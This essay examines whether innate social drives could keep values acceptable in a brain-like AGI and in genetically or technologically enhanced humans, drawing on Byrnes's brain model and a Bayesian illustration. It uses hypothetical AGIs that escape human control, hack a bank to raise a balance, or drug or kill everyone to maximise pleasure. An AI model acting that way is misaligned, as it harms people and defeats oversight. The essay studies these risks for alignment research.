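# Human innate drives as evidence about aligning brain-like artificial general intelligence

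## The brain model and the two proposals that depend on it

Healthy newborns have innate drives to feed when hungry, get away from pain and look at faces. Some AI safety researchers hope to build counterparts of the human social drives into a future machine with the full range of human abilities, so that it comes to care about people roughly as people care about one another. Others hope to make human beings far more intelligent than anyone now alive, and expect these people to keep humane values because they would still have the drives they inherited. If innate drives could keep a machine's values stable, would they do the same for a much more intelligent person, and how far does success or failure in one case count as evidence about the other?

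### Reward and alignment

Most of the debate uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. The reward function is the rule that turns events into that number. For a chess program, it might return 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The programmer doesn't specify forks or openings; the program finds them because they lead to wins. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, notes in *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026) that the same algorithm can learn Go instead if it is given a different reward function. He also sets out there the model of the brain on which the machine proposal rests.

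Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intended. This is difficult partly because a reward function is only a stand-in for that intention. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes the aim as getting systems to "do what we mean, not what we say", and a reward function corresponds to what we say. Weak learners rarely find ways to earn reward without doing what was intended, but strong ones search more widely and are more likely to find them. A reward function that worked well early on can therefore produce bad behaviour later, even if its code hasn't changed.

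### Learning and steering in the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether each part learns from scratch. A part that learns from scratch initially produces signals that are useless to the animal and becomes useful only by learning during the animal's lifetime, much like an artificial neural network that starts from random settings. He puts the cortex, striatum and cerebellum in this class, counting the hippocampus and much of the amygdala among them, and calls it the learning subsystem. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about another 10%. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. Its rules evolved, are encoded in the genome, and work from birth. Some of them control the body directly. For example, a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects a dark shape expanding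 overhead connects straight to a circuit for running away. Others send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

An innate drive here means one component of the reward function that the steering subsystem computes. Drives explain why human and squirrel cortexes develop such different skills despite running broadly similar learning algorithms. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's brainstem rewards high standing with other people, among many other things. Byrnes admits that this picture is oversimplified, but it shows how the brainstem supplies the rewards and the cortex does the learning.

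When a child eats cake for the first time, taste circuits in the brainstem detect something rich in energy, and the steering subsystem issues a reward. The learning subsystem, which has been modeling the kitchen, the candles and the word "cake", adjusts so that the things that came before the reward become attractive in themselves. A month later the child sees a bakery box and wants what is inside. A few years later, the same child may save pocket money for cake or learn to bake. Nothing in the brainstem corresponds to a bakery or to money. The child learned these desires by growing up in a particular culture, starting from a drive that is innate and very old.

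To explain how a fixed circuit can respond to a bakery box, Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One of them might predict an imminent sweet taste. Its connections to cortical neurons strengthen if those neurons help the prediction and fade if they don't, until the mere thought of the box activates it. The steering subsystem can react to that prediction although it can't process the thought behind it. Adam Marblestone, who has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, explains this account in the magazine *Asterisk*. He also applies it to the shame a scientist feels after blundering in front of an admired colleague, where the learned concepts are far more abstract and the reaction is just as involuntary.

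Byrnes goes further and holds that every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, traces back directly or indirectly to the steering subsystem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) he supports this with the example of MuZero, an AI program that masters board games by reinforcement learning. If its reward function always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and wouldn't start fighting for justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and sociability, as well as groups that coordinate aggression. The MuZero example shows that this kind of learner needs some source of motivation, but not that the hypothalamus and brainstem are the brain's only source. The rodent findings bear on that question more directly, though Byrnes is extrapolating when he expects the same of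 people.

### A contested division

Neuroscientists have not agreed that the brain divides this way, and their opinion is hard to gauge because few have asked the question. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised in 2026), Byrnes says that connectionist modellers such as Randall O'Reilly agree with him and that most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, disagree. These psychologists hold that the cortex comes with evolved modules for particular jobs.

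There is some evidence for modules. The same patches of cortex do the same jobs in most people, damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces, and the young of various mammals manage complex behaviour from birth. Byrnes thinks an innate wiring diagram can deliver visual input to the same region in everyone without putting any knowledge there, and that the brainstem can control a newborn's behaviour on its own. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But experiments on newborns are hard for either side to rely on. Researchers have argued for decades over whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music provoke the same response. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from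 how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is a good reason for him to keep using it but a weaker reason for others to accept it.

Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". As independent support, he points to a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. An elaborate innate steering system would need more specialised parts than a general-purpose learning system. The finding supports the steering half of the model better than the learning half, because a cortex with few cell types could still have innate content in its connections.

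The dispute matters for both proposals. If some human concern for others comes from an evolved module in the cortex, engineers who copied only the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss part of what makes people kind, and enlarging or rewiring someone's cortex could directly disturb that part.

### Social-instinct AGI

Byrnes studies the brain with brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. A brain-like AGI, which no one has built, would learn and plan with algorithms like the brain's and a reward function that its programmers choose. It would build a model of the world, use it to predict a plan's results, and score the plan with a learned critic that estimates future reward. Today's leading AI systems are based on large language models, which *Bounded Alignment* (2025) places in a statistical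 and decision-theoretic tradition rather than a biological one.

Programmers could put anything in the reward function of a brain-like AGI, but Byrnes expects them to leave out the drives that make people kind, because he thinks intelligence doesn't need them. High-functioning sociopaths understand language, science and other people, carry out elaborate plans, and can correctly answer questions about honour without caring about it. A developer in a hurry would therefore copy the learning subsystem, add a drive that learning does seem to require, such as curiosity, and add whatever reward made the system do its job.

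Social-instinct AGI is the alternative he has worked on. Researchers would first work out which circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem give rise to compassion, guilt and respect for norms, and what those circuits compute. They would then drop jealousy, bloodlust and the desire for status, and write the remaining drives into the machine's reward function. Finally, they would give the machine suitable experience, including time with people. They would base their confidence on knowing the process that produced the machine's goals, whereas in the rival approach they would choose a particular goal and try to install it.

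The editing could go wrong in ways that nobody can yet predict. For instance, Byrnes has suggested that the human sense of fairness may grow out of the same innate reactions as jealousy, so a machine without jealousy might not care about fairness either. People have also tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, sometimes with violent results, because the animals lack the drives that a human upbringing depends on. A machine with human drives but no human upbringing would be no safer.

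In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the latest version of the proposal, Byrnes narrows the list of candidate drives to two: Sympathy Reward, for the good feelings of others, and Approval Reward, for their good opinion of oneself. He starts from people because he argues that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if humans can't, there is no hope whatever anyone builds. This argument depends heavily on how human-like the machines are, and Byrnes warns that the same drives may produce different behaviour in something that never had a human body or grew up at human speed. He currently favours a truth-seeking machine with social drives from the nerdier end of the human range. He expects this design to fail, but thinks the other plans he knows of are worse.

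An earlier version of the idea came from David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly, some years before Byrnes began his series. They argued that when a machine imitates the essential computations of human thought, engineers can and should use human psychology to reason about its safety. They proposed giving the machine basic drives towards social interaction and then raising it among people. Unlike Byrnes, they thought social drives might be essential to developing human-level cognition. If so, anyone who built a brain-like AGI would have to include at least some social drives, though not necessarily kind ones. On Byrnes's view, a builder could leave them out without lowering the system's scores on tests of ability. One of the four has since come to think the approach inadequate, partly because the drives are so hard to reverse-engineer and partly because people behave well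 mainly within a particular social setting.

### Human intelligence amplification

Human intelligence amplification covers any method that makes people much more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on it, sets a target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably nobody ever has.

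The purpose is mostly to get better alignment researchers. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) Benson-Tilsen credits the hope to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, who would delay AGI for as long as possible and have much smarter people solve alignment in the meantime. Benson-Tilsen's own argument is that a first AGI allows no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a failure kills everyone they have to get the theory right beforehand, and theory of that difficulty takes more brainpower than humanity now has. The main methods are these:

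- Germline engineering produces a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high intelligence, which scientists could assemble by gene editing or by repeated selection.
- Adult gene editing puts such variants into the brain cells of grown people, with an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations.
- Signalling molecules might switch an adult brain back into states such as a child's readiness to learn.
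- Electrical implants could link distant areas of one brain, or two people's brains, though current devices offer fewer than 10,000 connections and a major effect within one brain would probably take more than a million.
- Neural transplantation adds upwards of a hundred million laboratory-grown neurons to a living brain.
- Brain emulation scans a brain, runs it as software and then improves the software.

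Benson-Tilsen has most faith in germline engineering and estimates how much it could raise IQ. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, about one third. Selecting a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. For a child of average parents, that is less than half of the seven standard deviations needed, and reaching seven would require better scores, stronger selection or gifted parents. Biologists also don't yet know how to give an engineered cell the chemical markings on its DNA that healthy development requires, which Benson-Tilsen regards as the main bottleneck.

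As for values, every method on the list except emulation starts from an ordinary human brain and modifies it, so its supporters can expect the steering subsystem to survive more or less intact. Benson-Tilsen worries more about emulation because the structures beneath the cortex are especially closely tied to values, vary more in their physiology than the cortex, and would be harder to model correctly. Engineers who filled the gaps by trial and error could produce a human-like mind with distorted values. The other methods deserve some suspicion too. An edited genome is present in every cell of the child, including those of the hypothalamus, and a score built to predict IQ doesn't show how the chosen variants affect those cells.

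### What anchoring can mean

The claim that innate drives anchor a learner's values can mean three things. It may mean that the drives persist, so the same rules determine reward in the powerful adult mind as in the immature one. It may mean that values stay stable, so the learner keeps caring about the same things, without value drift (change that its earlier self would not have endorsed). Or it may mean that values stay acceptable, so everyone else could live with what the learner wants once it has the power to get it. Persistence doesn't guarantee stability. Western opinion on slavery reversed within a few centuries, and the human hypothalamus can hardly have changed much in that time.

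A drive that persists can still lead to unacceptable values. Byrnes imagines a programmer who gives a machine an innate drive to increase the balance of a certain bank account. While the machine is weak, it makes money in ways its owner likes. Once it is competent enough, it might borrow heavily or hack into the bank's website, and it has a reason to escape human control because people might stop it. The drive has not changed, and the desire for a larger balance has arguably stayed stable too. The machine's values became unacceptable in practice because its abilities grew. Few people would choose this drive for a machine they hoped would be kind, but Byrnes thinks the problem is general and that nobody yet knows how to write any drive, however benign it sounds, that would be certain to keep the resulting AGI under control.

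Both proposals need values that stay acceptable, and keeping values fixed can work against that. According to Byrnes, if designers don't lock in some present values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, they can't reason about what a machine will want after its knowledge and technology have changed beyond recognition. But locking them in prevents moral growth and makes the system brittle. He finds both options hard to accept and leans towards leaving values unlocked, because human societies already live that way.

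## The argument that the two proposals stand or fall together

An enhanced person and a social-instinct AGI would come about in very different ways, but trusting either because of its drives requires believing that a suitable fixed set of innate drives keeps a learner's values acceptable well beyond ordinary human ability. If this shared claim is false, both proposals lose their main support. Either could still go wrong for its own reasons even if the claim is true, so a problem with one is only sometimes a problem for the other.

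### The premises

The argument for linking the two cases has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Both an enhanced person and a social-instinct AGI combine a learner with a steering system that supplies its rewards.
2. In both, the learner becomes far more capable while the drives stay as they were.
3. In both, the drives are the main reason to expect acceptable values at the end.
4. Whatever lets drives hold a growing learner's values in one case would do the same in the other, because it depends on how steering and learning interact and hardly at all on whether neurons or computer chips do the work.
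5. Therefore, if the drives fail to anchor values in either case, that counts against both proposals, and if they succeed in either, that counts in favour of both.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Premise 1 is true of the machine by design, but true of people only if Byrnes's disputed division of the brain is roughly right. If some concern for others comes from the cortex instead, an enhanced person would have a source of concern that the machine lacks, and good results with people would be weak evidence about machines.

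Premise 2 could fail if scientists accidentally altered a person's drives, or if a machine's owners deliberately altered the machine's. In *Two paths forward* (2022, since revised), part 12 of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes expects that competition in a world with many AGIs would push developers to replace generous machines with selfish and ruthless ones, but nobody can yet revise a person's hypothalamus that way.

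Premise 3 is about people's reasons for hope, so no brain experiment could settle it, but it can be more or less true. Besides innate drives, an enhanced person would have parents, friends, laws and colleagues of similar ability, and these might keep that person's values acceptable even after the drives had stopped shaping them. The more these other supports matter, the weaker the link between the two cases.

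Premise 4 has the least evidence, since nobody has observed a greatly enhanced person or a brain-like AGI. Byrnes describes an easy and a hard way to argue from people to machines. The easy argument is that the machine is inside the human range in every respect, so everything known about people applies to it. He rejects this because the machine would lack a human body and upbringing, and might have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. The hard argument requires knowing exactly how social drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions, and he compares that knowledge to a textbook that no one has written yet. Strictly, the easy argument also fails for an enhanced person, whose intelligence would be outside the human range. But a person who is unusual in one respect is much closer to the known cases than a machine that is unusual in many.

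The word "suitable" also covers two different sets of drives. Enhanced people would keep all the human drives, including the nasty ones, while designers of a social-instinct AGI would leave some out. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two drives that are mirror images of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Schadenfreude Reward makes the suffering of enemies pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights with them. Byrnes suspects that the brain has something like a setting for whether another person is a friend or an enemy, and that a programmer could fix it permanently at "friend". If enhanced people turned out badly through spite, that would show that the full human set is unsuitable, but an edited set might still work. But he isn't sure the edit is safe, because a machine that lacks a major human emotion may be worse at simulating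 how people feel, and its sympathy depends on that simulation.

### How Byrnes has linked the two cases

Byrnes connected the two cases as early as 2020, when a reader doubted that the brainstem steers the cortex well. The reader noted that people abstain from sex and take up utilitarianism, and suggested that the steering may fail in unfamiliar conditions and not be worth copying. Byrnes replied that copying it might produce a machine that cared about people as much as people care about one another, and for the same underlying reasons. He thought engineers could probably do better than an ordinary person with amplified intelligence, for instance by reducing jealousy and increasing caution. As a threshold for success, he suggested a machine at least as wise and kind as Paul Christiano or Carl Shulman, two AI safety researchers whom Yudkowsky had said he would more or less trust with control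 of the universe. Byrnes also raised the main difficulty himself, saying he didn't know whether a wise and benevolent person would stay that way forever if someone greatly increased their intelligence.

That question is about enhancement, but Byrnes asked it while listing things that could go wrong with a machine. He was right to, because even a machine with a perfect copy of the best human motives would be only as safe as an equally powerful mind with those motives.

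Around the same time he described what would count as evidence for or against building machines with human social instincts. He would be discouraged to learn that the instincts can't be separated from having a human body and living among people, or that sympathy can't exist without jealousy and self-interest. He would be encouraged if researchers learned to install the instincts so securely that a machine couldn't turn off its own sympathy. The first discovery would weaken only the machine proposal, since enhanced people would keep their bodies. The second would also weaken the machine proposal more than the enhancement proposal, because enhancement never depended on removing jealousy. Whether a clever learner can turn off its sympathy matters equally for both, because an enhanced person who could do that at will would no longer be restrained by sympathy either.

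In a later exchange, a critic suggested that human cognitive limits help drive moral development. If so, engineers might learn to make a brain-like AI trustworthy at human level but never learn to do it for the same design with ten times the resources. Byrnes replied that exceptionally inventive people don't seem to have worse motives than anyone else. He asked whether the critic would worry about becoming malign if given more time to reflect, more working memory and a longer attention span. Presumably few people would, but their intuition about having a somewhat better memory is evidence only about a small step, and people may not foresee changes in their own values. Byrnes is more cautious in *Two paths forward*, where he writes that he doesn't know whether more intelligence would systematically change a machine's motivations, and that he would hesitate to extrapolate any human pattern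 far beyond the normal range.

His 2026 premise is that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. This makes the same connection in the hopeful direction, but it doesn't establish the shared claim. If humanity reaches a good future, it will probably be through billions of people of roughly comparable power arguing with one another and enforcing laws. That success wouldn't show that one of them could be trusted with vastly more ability than the rest.

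*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also uses the comparison as a defence, in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist who both represent Byrnes's own thinking. The pessimist imagines a machine that wants people to feel good and also wants to respect social norms. It might slowly shift the norms, without quite intending to, until they allowed it to fill the world with artificial bliss. The optimist replies, "Wouldn't your pessimistic stance apply to humans too?" and adds that normal people don't force one another into machines that simulate pleasure. The pessimist agrees about the short term but thinks human culture may be heading the same way in the long term. The optimist answers that culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AI could foresee where its own influence was leading.

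The optimist's question is a useful check on any objection to social-instinct AGI. If an objection, when applied to people, predicts something people plainly don't do, either it is wrong or it depends on some difference between people and the machine. Ordinary people can't test an objection about great ability, because none of them has it, but enhanced people could, since they would combine human drives with unusual ability. Byrnes doesn't treat the human example as proof. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he wrote that he hadn't meant to suggest that giving an AGI Approval Reward was definitely a great plan.

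### An illustrative calculation

A simple probability model shows how much a result in one case should change expectations about the other. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Let C be the shared claim, H the outcome that enhanced people keep acceptable values, and G the outcome that a social-instinct AGI does. The model starts from these assumptions:

- P(C) = 0.5, so the shared claim is as likely to be true as false.
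- P(H|C) = 0.8 and P(H|not C) = 0.2. Enhanced people probably turn out well if the claim is true, and sometimes do even if it is false, because they have other supports.
- P(G|C) = 0.5 and P(G|not C) = 0.05. The machine has only an even chance if the claim is true, because engineers may copy the drives badly, and almost no chance if it is false.
- H and G are independent once the truth of C is known, so they influence each other's probability only through C.

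Before anyone tries either proposal, P(H) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, and P(G) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275.

Now suppose enhanced people fail to keep acceptable values. The probability of this failure was 0.2 if the shared claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, therefore lowers the probability of C to (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.20. The machine's prospects fall with it, to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. The same steps give the other results:

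| What happens | Probability of C | Probability of H | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Enhanced people fail | 0.20 | (failed) | 0.14 |
| Enhanced people succeed | 0.80 | (succeeded) | 0.41 |
| The machine fails | 0.34 | 0.41 | (failed) |
| The machine succeeds | 0.91 | 0.75 | (succeeded) |

Failure among enhanced people roughly halves the machine's chance of success, but failure of the machine lowers the chance of success for enhanced people only from 0.50 to 0.41, because the machine was likely to fail anyway. The machine's probability of failure is 0.95 if the shared claim is false and 0.5 if it is true, so its failure is less than twice as likely if the claim is false. Failure among enhanced people is four times as likely if the claim is false. Success of the machine is the least expected result and the most informative, because it is ten times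 as likely if the claim is true.

How much we can learn about people from a failed machine depends mostly on how well engineers can copy human drives. If they copied drives well enough that P(G|C) were 0.9, a failed machine would lower H to 0.26. If they copied them so badly that P(G|C) were 0.1, H would hardly change, ending at 0.49. Supporters of enhancement should therefore worry much less about a failure in the near future, when nobody understands the relevant brain circuits well, than about the same failure after neuroscientists had worked those circuits out.

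### What kind of failure it was

The model knows only that a proposal failed. Investigators would usually know something about why, and the reason can matter more than the result.

The shared claim itself fails if the drives work exactly as they do in ordinary people but the learner's values become unacceptable as it grows much more capable. A reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on people enhanced far beyond the present human range, described how this could happen. Someone who is kind but has made no particular commitment to the people now alive might reason their way to a form of utilitarianism. The reader argued that nearly every form of it would approve of using the matter in existing people's bodies for something better. The essay's author replied that a mind that grew out of kindness probably wouldn't kill people for their atoms. But if the reader is right, the argument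 would be as dangerous in a machine as in a person, because neither would need faulty drives to find it convincing. A failure like this in one proposal therefore applies fully to the other. In the example, learning that C is false lowers H to 0.20 and G to 0.05.

A second possibility is that the engineered copy was bad. Byrnes thinks we are unlikely to reverse-engineer the social circuits completely, and that it is more realistic to hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry responsible for most human social behaviour. The missing parts might matter. People also seem to have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and gentle touch. If a machine's versions were poor, it might be as indifferent to human beings as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Neither mistake would be much evidence about an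 enhanced person, whose detectors evolution has already built. The same is true if the copy was good but its owners later changed it under competitive pressure.

The enhancement method can fail too. If the chosen gene variants or an implant disturbed the hypothalamus, the person's values could go wrong because the drives had changed, which wouldn't show whether unchanged drives would have kept those values intact. The method might also fail to make anyone much more intelligent, which would leave the shared claim untested.

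Brain emulation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it enhances a person by making an engineered copy of one. Suppose an emulated person's values went wrong because the model of the brainstem was too crude. That failure would not count against the shared claim or hold lessons for people enhanced by other methods, but designers of a social-instinct AGI could learn a lot from it, since they need to copy much the same circuits. It would lower P(G|C) directly. H and G would then be connected by more than C, contrary to the calculation's assumption, so the calculation can understate how closely an emulated person and a social-instinct AGI are related.

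The cause of a failure may be hard to establish. Programmers can record every reward that a machine receives, but they would have to understand the human drive to know whether the machine's version matched it. Enhanced people have real human drives, but doctors can't measure them directly. Investigators might therefore only be able to estimate how likely each cause is, and those who wanted to continue with one proposal would have a motive to blame the other's engineering.

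The distinction matters in Byrnes's 2026 scenario, where he considers what to do once somebody has brain-like AGI and any earlier plan, including human intelligence amplification, has failed. If amplification failed because the children didn't have time to grow up, the chance that the AGI proposal works is still 0.275 in the example. If it failed because amplified people became dangerous, that chance is about half as large.

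### People who are “pre-aligned”

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known supporters of treating the two cases differently. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes humans as "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs aren't. They write that the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motivations as everyone else, and that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. They see no major problem in aligning such people beyond the familiar ones of getting a group to cooperate under the right incentives.

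Some critics find this inconsistent. Under Soares's essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), the commenter jdp argued that the real disagreement is over how far to trust complex systems that nobody can analyse part by part. If they can't be trusted enough to build a superintelligence, jdp argued, the same objection applies to biological enhancement and emulated brains. In jdp's view, someone terrified of machines smarter than people should be just as uncomfortable around people with IQs above 300 who still have ordinary animal instincts and a drive for status. This version of the symmetry argument is broader than the one about drives, because it would apply to any mind too complicated to inspect, including a large language model with no innate drives.

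A reply made elsewhere in the same debate distinguishes good outputs from good intentions. Training makes a language model produce text that people like, but the process inside the model that produces the text may have nothing to do with being nice. People do care about others to some extent, and they can be expected to go on caring unless their brains are radically changed. This is a reasonable answer if the comparison is with language models, but it is much weaker against social-instinct AGI, whose designers would be trying to give it the same kind of inner motives that people have, produced by the same kind of process. Anyone who argues that people will stay kind because their motives are real has to explain why a good copy of those motives wouldn't keep an AGI kind too.

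One possible explanation is that making the copy is the hard part. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues for enhancing people through brain–computer interfaces because the reward function in a human brain has demonstrably produced friendly people, while one written by programmers hasn't. This is why P(H|C) is higher than P(G|C) in the example, and it doesn't conflict with the shared claim. The essay also argues that people can observe their own minds, and that values could become more stable as intelligence and introspection improve together. It concedes that most people today are bad at keeping their values stable when they have just gained power. It therefore proposes choosing candidates with long records of helping others and enhancing several of them together, so that no one person's oddities decide the outcome.

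### Whether a limit on enhancement breaks the link

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer that they don't propose to make anyone vastly superintelligent. They want researchers who are one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and who might see through their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. These researchers would have years or decades for the work and would never have to keep their minds intact while growing a millionfold. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the candidates should be visibly altruistic from the start, and that enhancement should be slow and take place in an institution with well-designed incentives. They accept that it would still be reasonable to worry about a power grab.

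This does answer jdp's example. On the usual scale, an IQ of 300 is more than thirteen standard deviations above the mean. Benson-Tilsen's target is seven, which is probably only slightly above the most capable person who ever lived. That target is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

The limit also lets them replace the full shared claim with a more modest one, that drives keep values acceptable up to a step or two beyond the most capable people in history. The full claim implies the modest one, but the modest one could be true even if the full one is false. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the modest claim has a probability of 0.8 and the full claim still has 0.5, and that H now depends on the modest claim and G on the full one, with all the other numbers unchanged. H then starts at 0.68 and falls only to 0.64 if the machine fails. G still falls from 0.275 to 0.19 if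 enhanced people fail, and rises to 0.31 if they succeed, compared with 0.41 before.

So because of the limit, evidence that powerful machines go wrong mostly wouldn't count against enhancement, but evidence that enhanced people go wrong would still count against the machine proposal. If human drives can't keep a mind slightly more capable than von Neumann's aligned, it is hard to see why a copy of them would work in a far more capable one. Success with modestly enhanced people would support the machine proposal less than it first appears to, because the machine would be far more capable than they are.

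Yudkowsky and Soares also rely less on drives than the term "pre-aligned" suggests. Careful selection, slow enhancement and good institutions could help even if anchoring were weak, which makes premise 3 less true of their plan. But those same supports would also have to enforce the limit, because nothing about human drives makes a person stop at one or two steps. Emulation in particular has no natural stopping point, since software that has been improved once can be improved again. If modestly enhanced researchers still found alignment too hard, they would have to give up or go further. Going further would make the plan depend on the full shared claim again, and everything that counts against that claim would apply.

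A developer might try the same defence for a social-instinct AGI by limiting its ability to slightly above that of the best human researchers. If that were possible, the modest claim would also cover the AGI, and results from either case would again be informative about the other. But Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like AGI to stay at that level. In his scenario, there are already straightforward ways to make it far more powerful. Even the truth-seeking adviser he prefers, which would only talk to people about its ideas, would be much better at this work than he is and think a hundred times faster.

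## How fixed drives could keep or lose their hold on a growing learner

If innate drives hold values steady in both people and machines, a fixed circuit must keep influencing a changing learner. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism for people in enough detail to show where it might fail as the learner becomes more capable. He is confident about its early steps but calls the later ones speculative, and nobody has yet found most of the cells it requires.

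### From a face to an adult value

The process starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes them as responding to simple patterns of shape and movement, so a spider detector also responds to centipedes and can miss a venomous spider that keeps still. The detectors for other people are just as crude. When a face or voice triggers one, it switches on a signal in the steering subsystem that amounts to "another person is here".

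But most of social life has no characteristic shape or sound. Suppose a colleague tells Maria that her boss, Zoe, praised her work. Maria is pleased at once, although no brainstem circuit could recognise second-hand praise. She learned all the concepts involved after birth, and her cortex stores them as unlabelled patterns of activity, so no gene can specify a connection from the thought "Zoe praised me" to the circuits for social reward. The symbol grounding problem is how innate circuitry can respond to such concepts anyway. Byrnes described it in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, before he had a solution.

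His solution relies on Thought Assessors, the learned predictors that also explain the child's reaction to a bakery box. One of them learns to predict the person signal, and the face and voice detectors correct it while Zoe is in the room. Before long it responds to Zoe's name or a memory of her. Its output can also turn on the signal without the detectors, so the signal comes on when Maria is alone and thinks about Zoe. The genes only had to specify the detectors and the learning rule.

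How the brainstem could register what Zoe feels is harder to explain. Maria's cortex contains a model of her own feelings, which signals from her body normally keep accurate. Another predictor learns from her experience which patterns in that model go with real stress or pleasure. Byrnes suggests that when the person signal comes on, Maria's attention to her own body lapses for a fraction of a second, and the model settles into whatever feeling best fits the rest of her thought, which is about Zoe. If Zoe looks tense, the pattern for stress becomes active and the predictor signals stress. Because the person signal is on at the same moment, the steering subsystem can treat the stress as Zoe's. The predictor doesn't learn during these lapses. If it did, it would gradually stop responding to Zoe's stress, because Maria's own body shows no stress at those moments.

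This works only for feelings, because the steering subsystem has signals for arousal, pain and pleasure but none for saxophones. No innate drive can respond directly to the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

The last step turns reward into desire, as it did with the cake. If Zoe is a friend and seems happy, the steering subsystem issues a reward, and Maria comes to want Zoe's happiness for its own sake. *Social drives 1* (2025) adds that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, and otherwise the learner soon unlearns it. So on this account, Maria's drives have to keep supporting her kindness after childhood, and it could fade if they stopped.

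Psychologists have long argued over whether anyone wants another person's good as an end. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Dan Batson defends the hypothesis that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. La Rochefoucauld held instead that even the most disinterested love is a bargain. Byrnes's model partly supports both views. Reward shaped Maria's desire for Zoe to be happy, but she sincerely wants Zoe's happiness and may never think about reward, though a sincere desire like hers can still be lost.

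Human brains must solve the grounding problem somehow. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that natural selection got many people to care intensely about status, an abstract idea that each of them had to learn to recognise. So evolution can attach motivation to a learned concept, though this doesn't show that Byrnes has found how.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

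Byrnes thinks one circuit produces both of the drives he hopes to copy. The circuit responds to another person's apparent pleasure or displeasure. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether the other person's pleasure feels good or bad, and physical arousal determines how strong the feeling is. Maria may like her neighbour as much as her boss, but her boss's moods affect her more because more depends on them.

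The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about Maria. The feeling her brain registers is then the other person's feeling about her, so she comes to want people to like her. Byrnes calls the rewards from these moments Approval Reward and the circuit's other rewards Sympathy Reward. The balance between the two varies because people react to different occasions. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely notices a voice across the room will end up caring more about being liked than about how others are doing. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which would weaken both kinds of reward but not hunger.

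Sympathy Reward on its own produces a consequentialist desire, one that concerns only how things turn out. The agent wants people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, by whatever means. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects a very powerful machine with only this desire to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or to kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. As with the machine that wanted a larger bank balance, people who objected would be obstacles. He sees a faint version of this desire in ordinary people. If a magical antidepressant existed, sympathy would give us some reason to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink.

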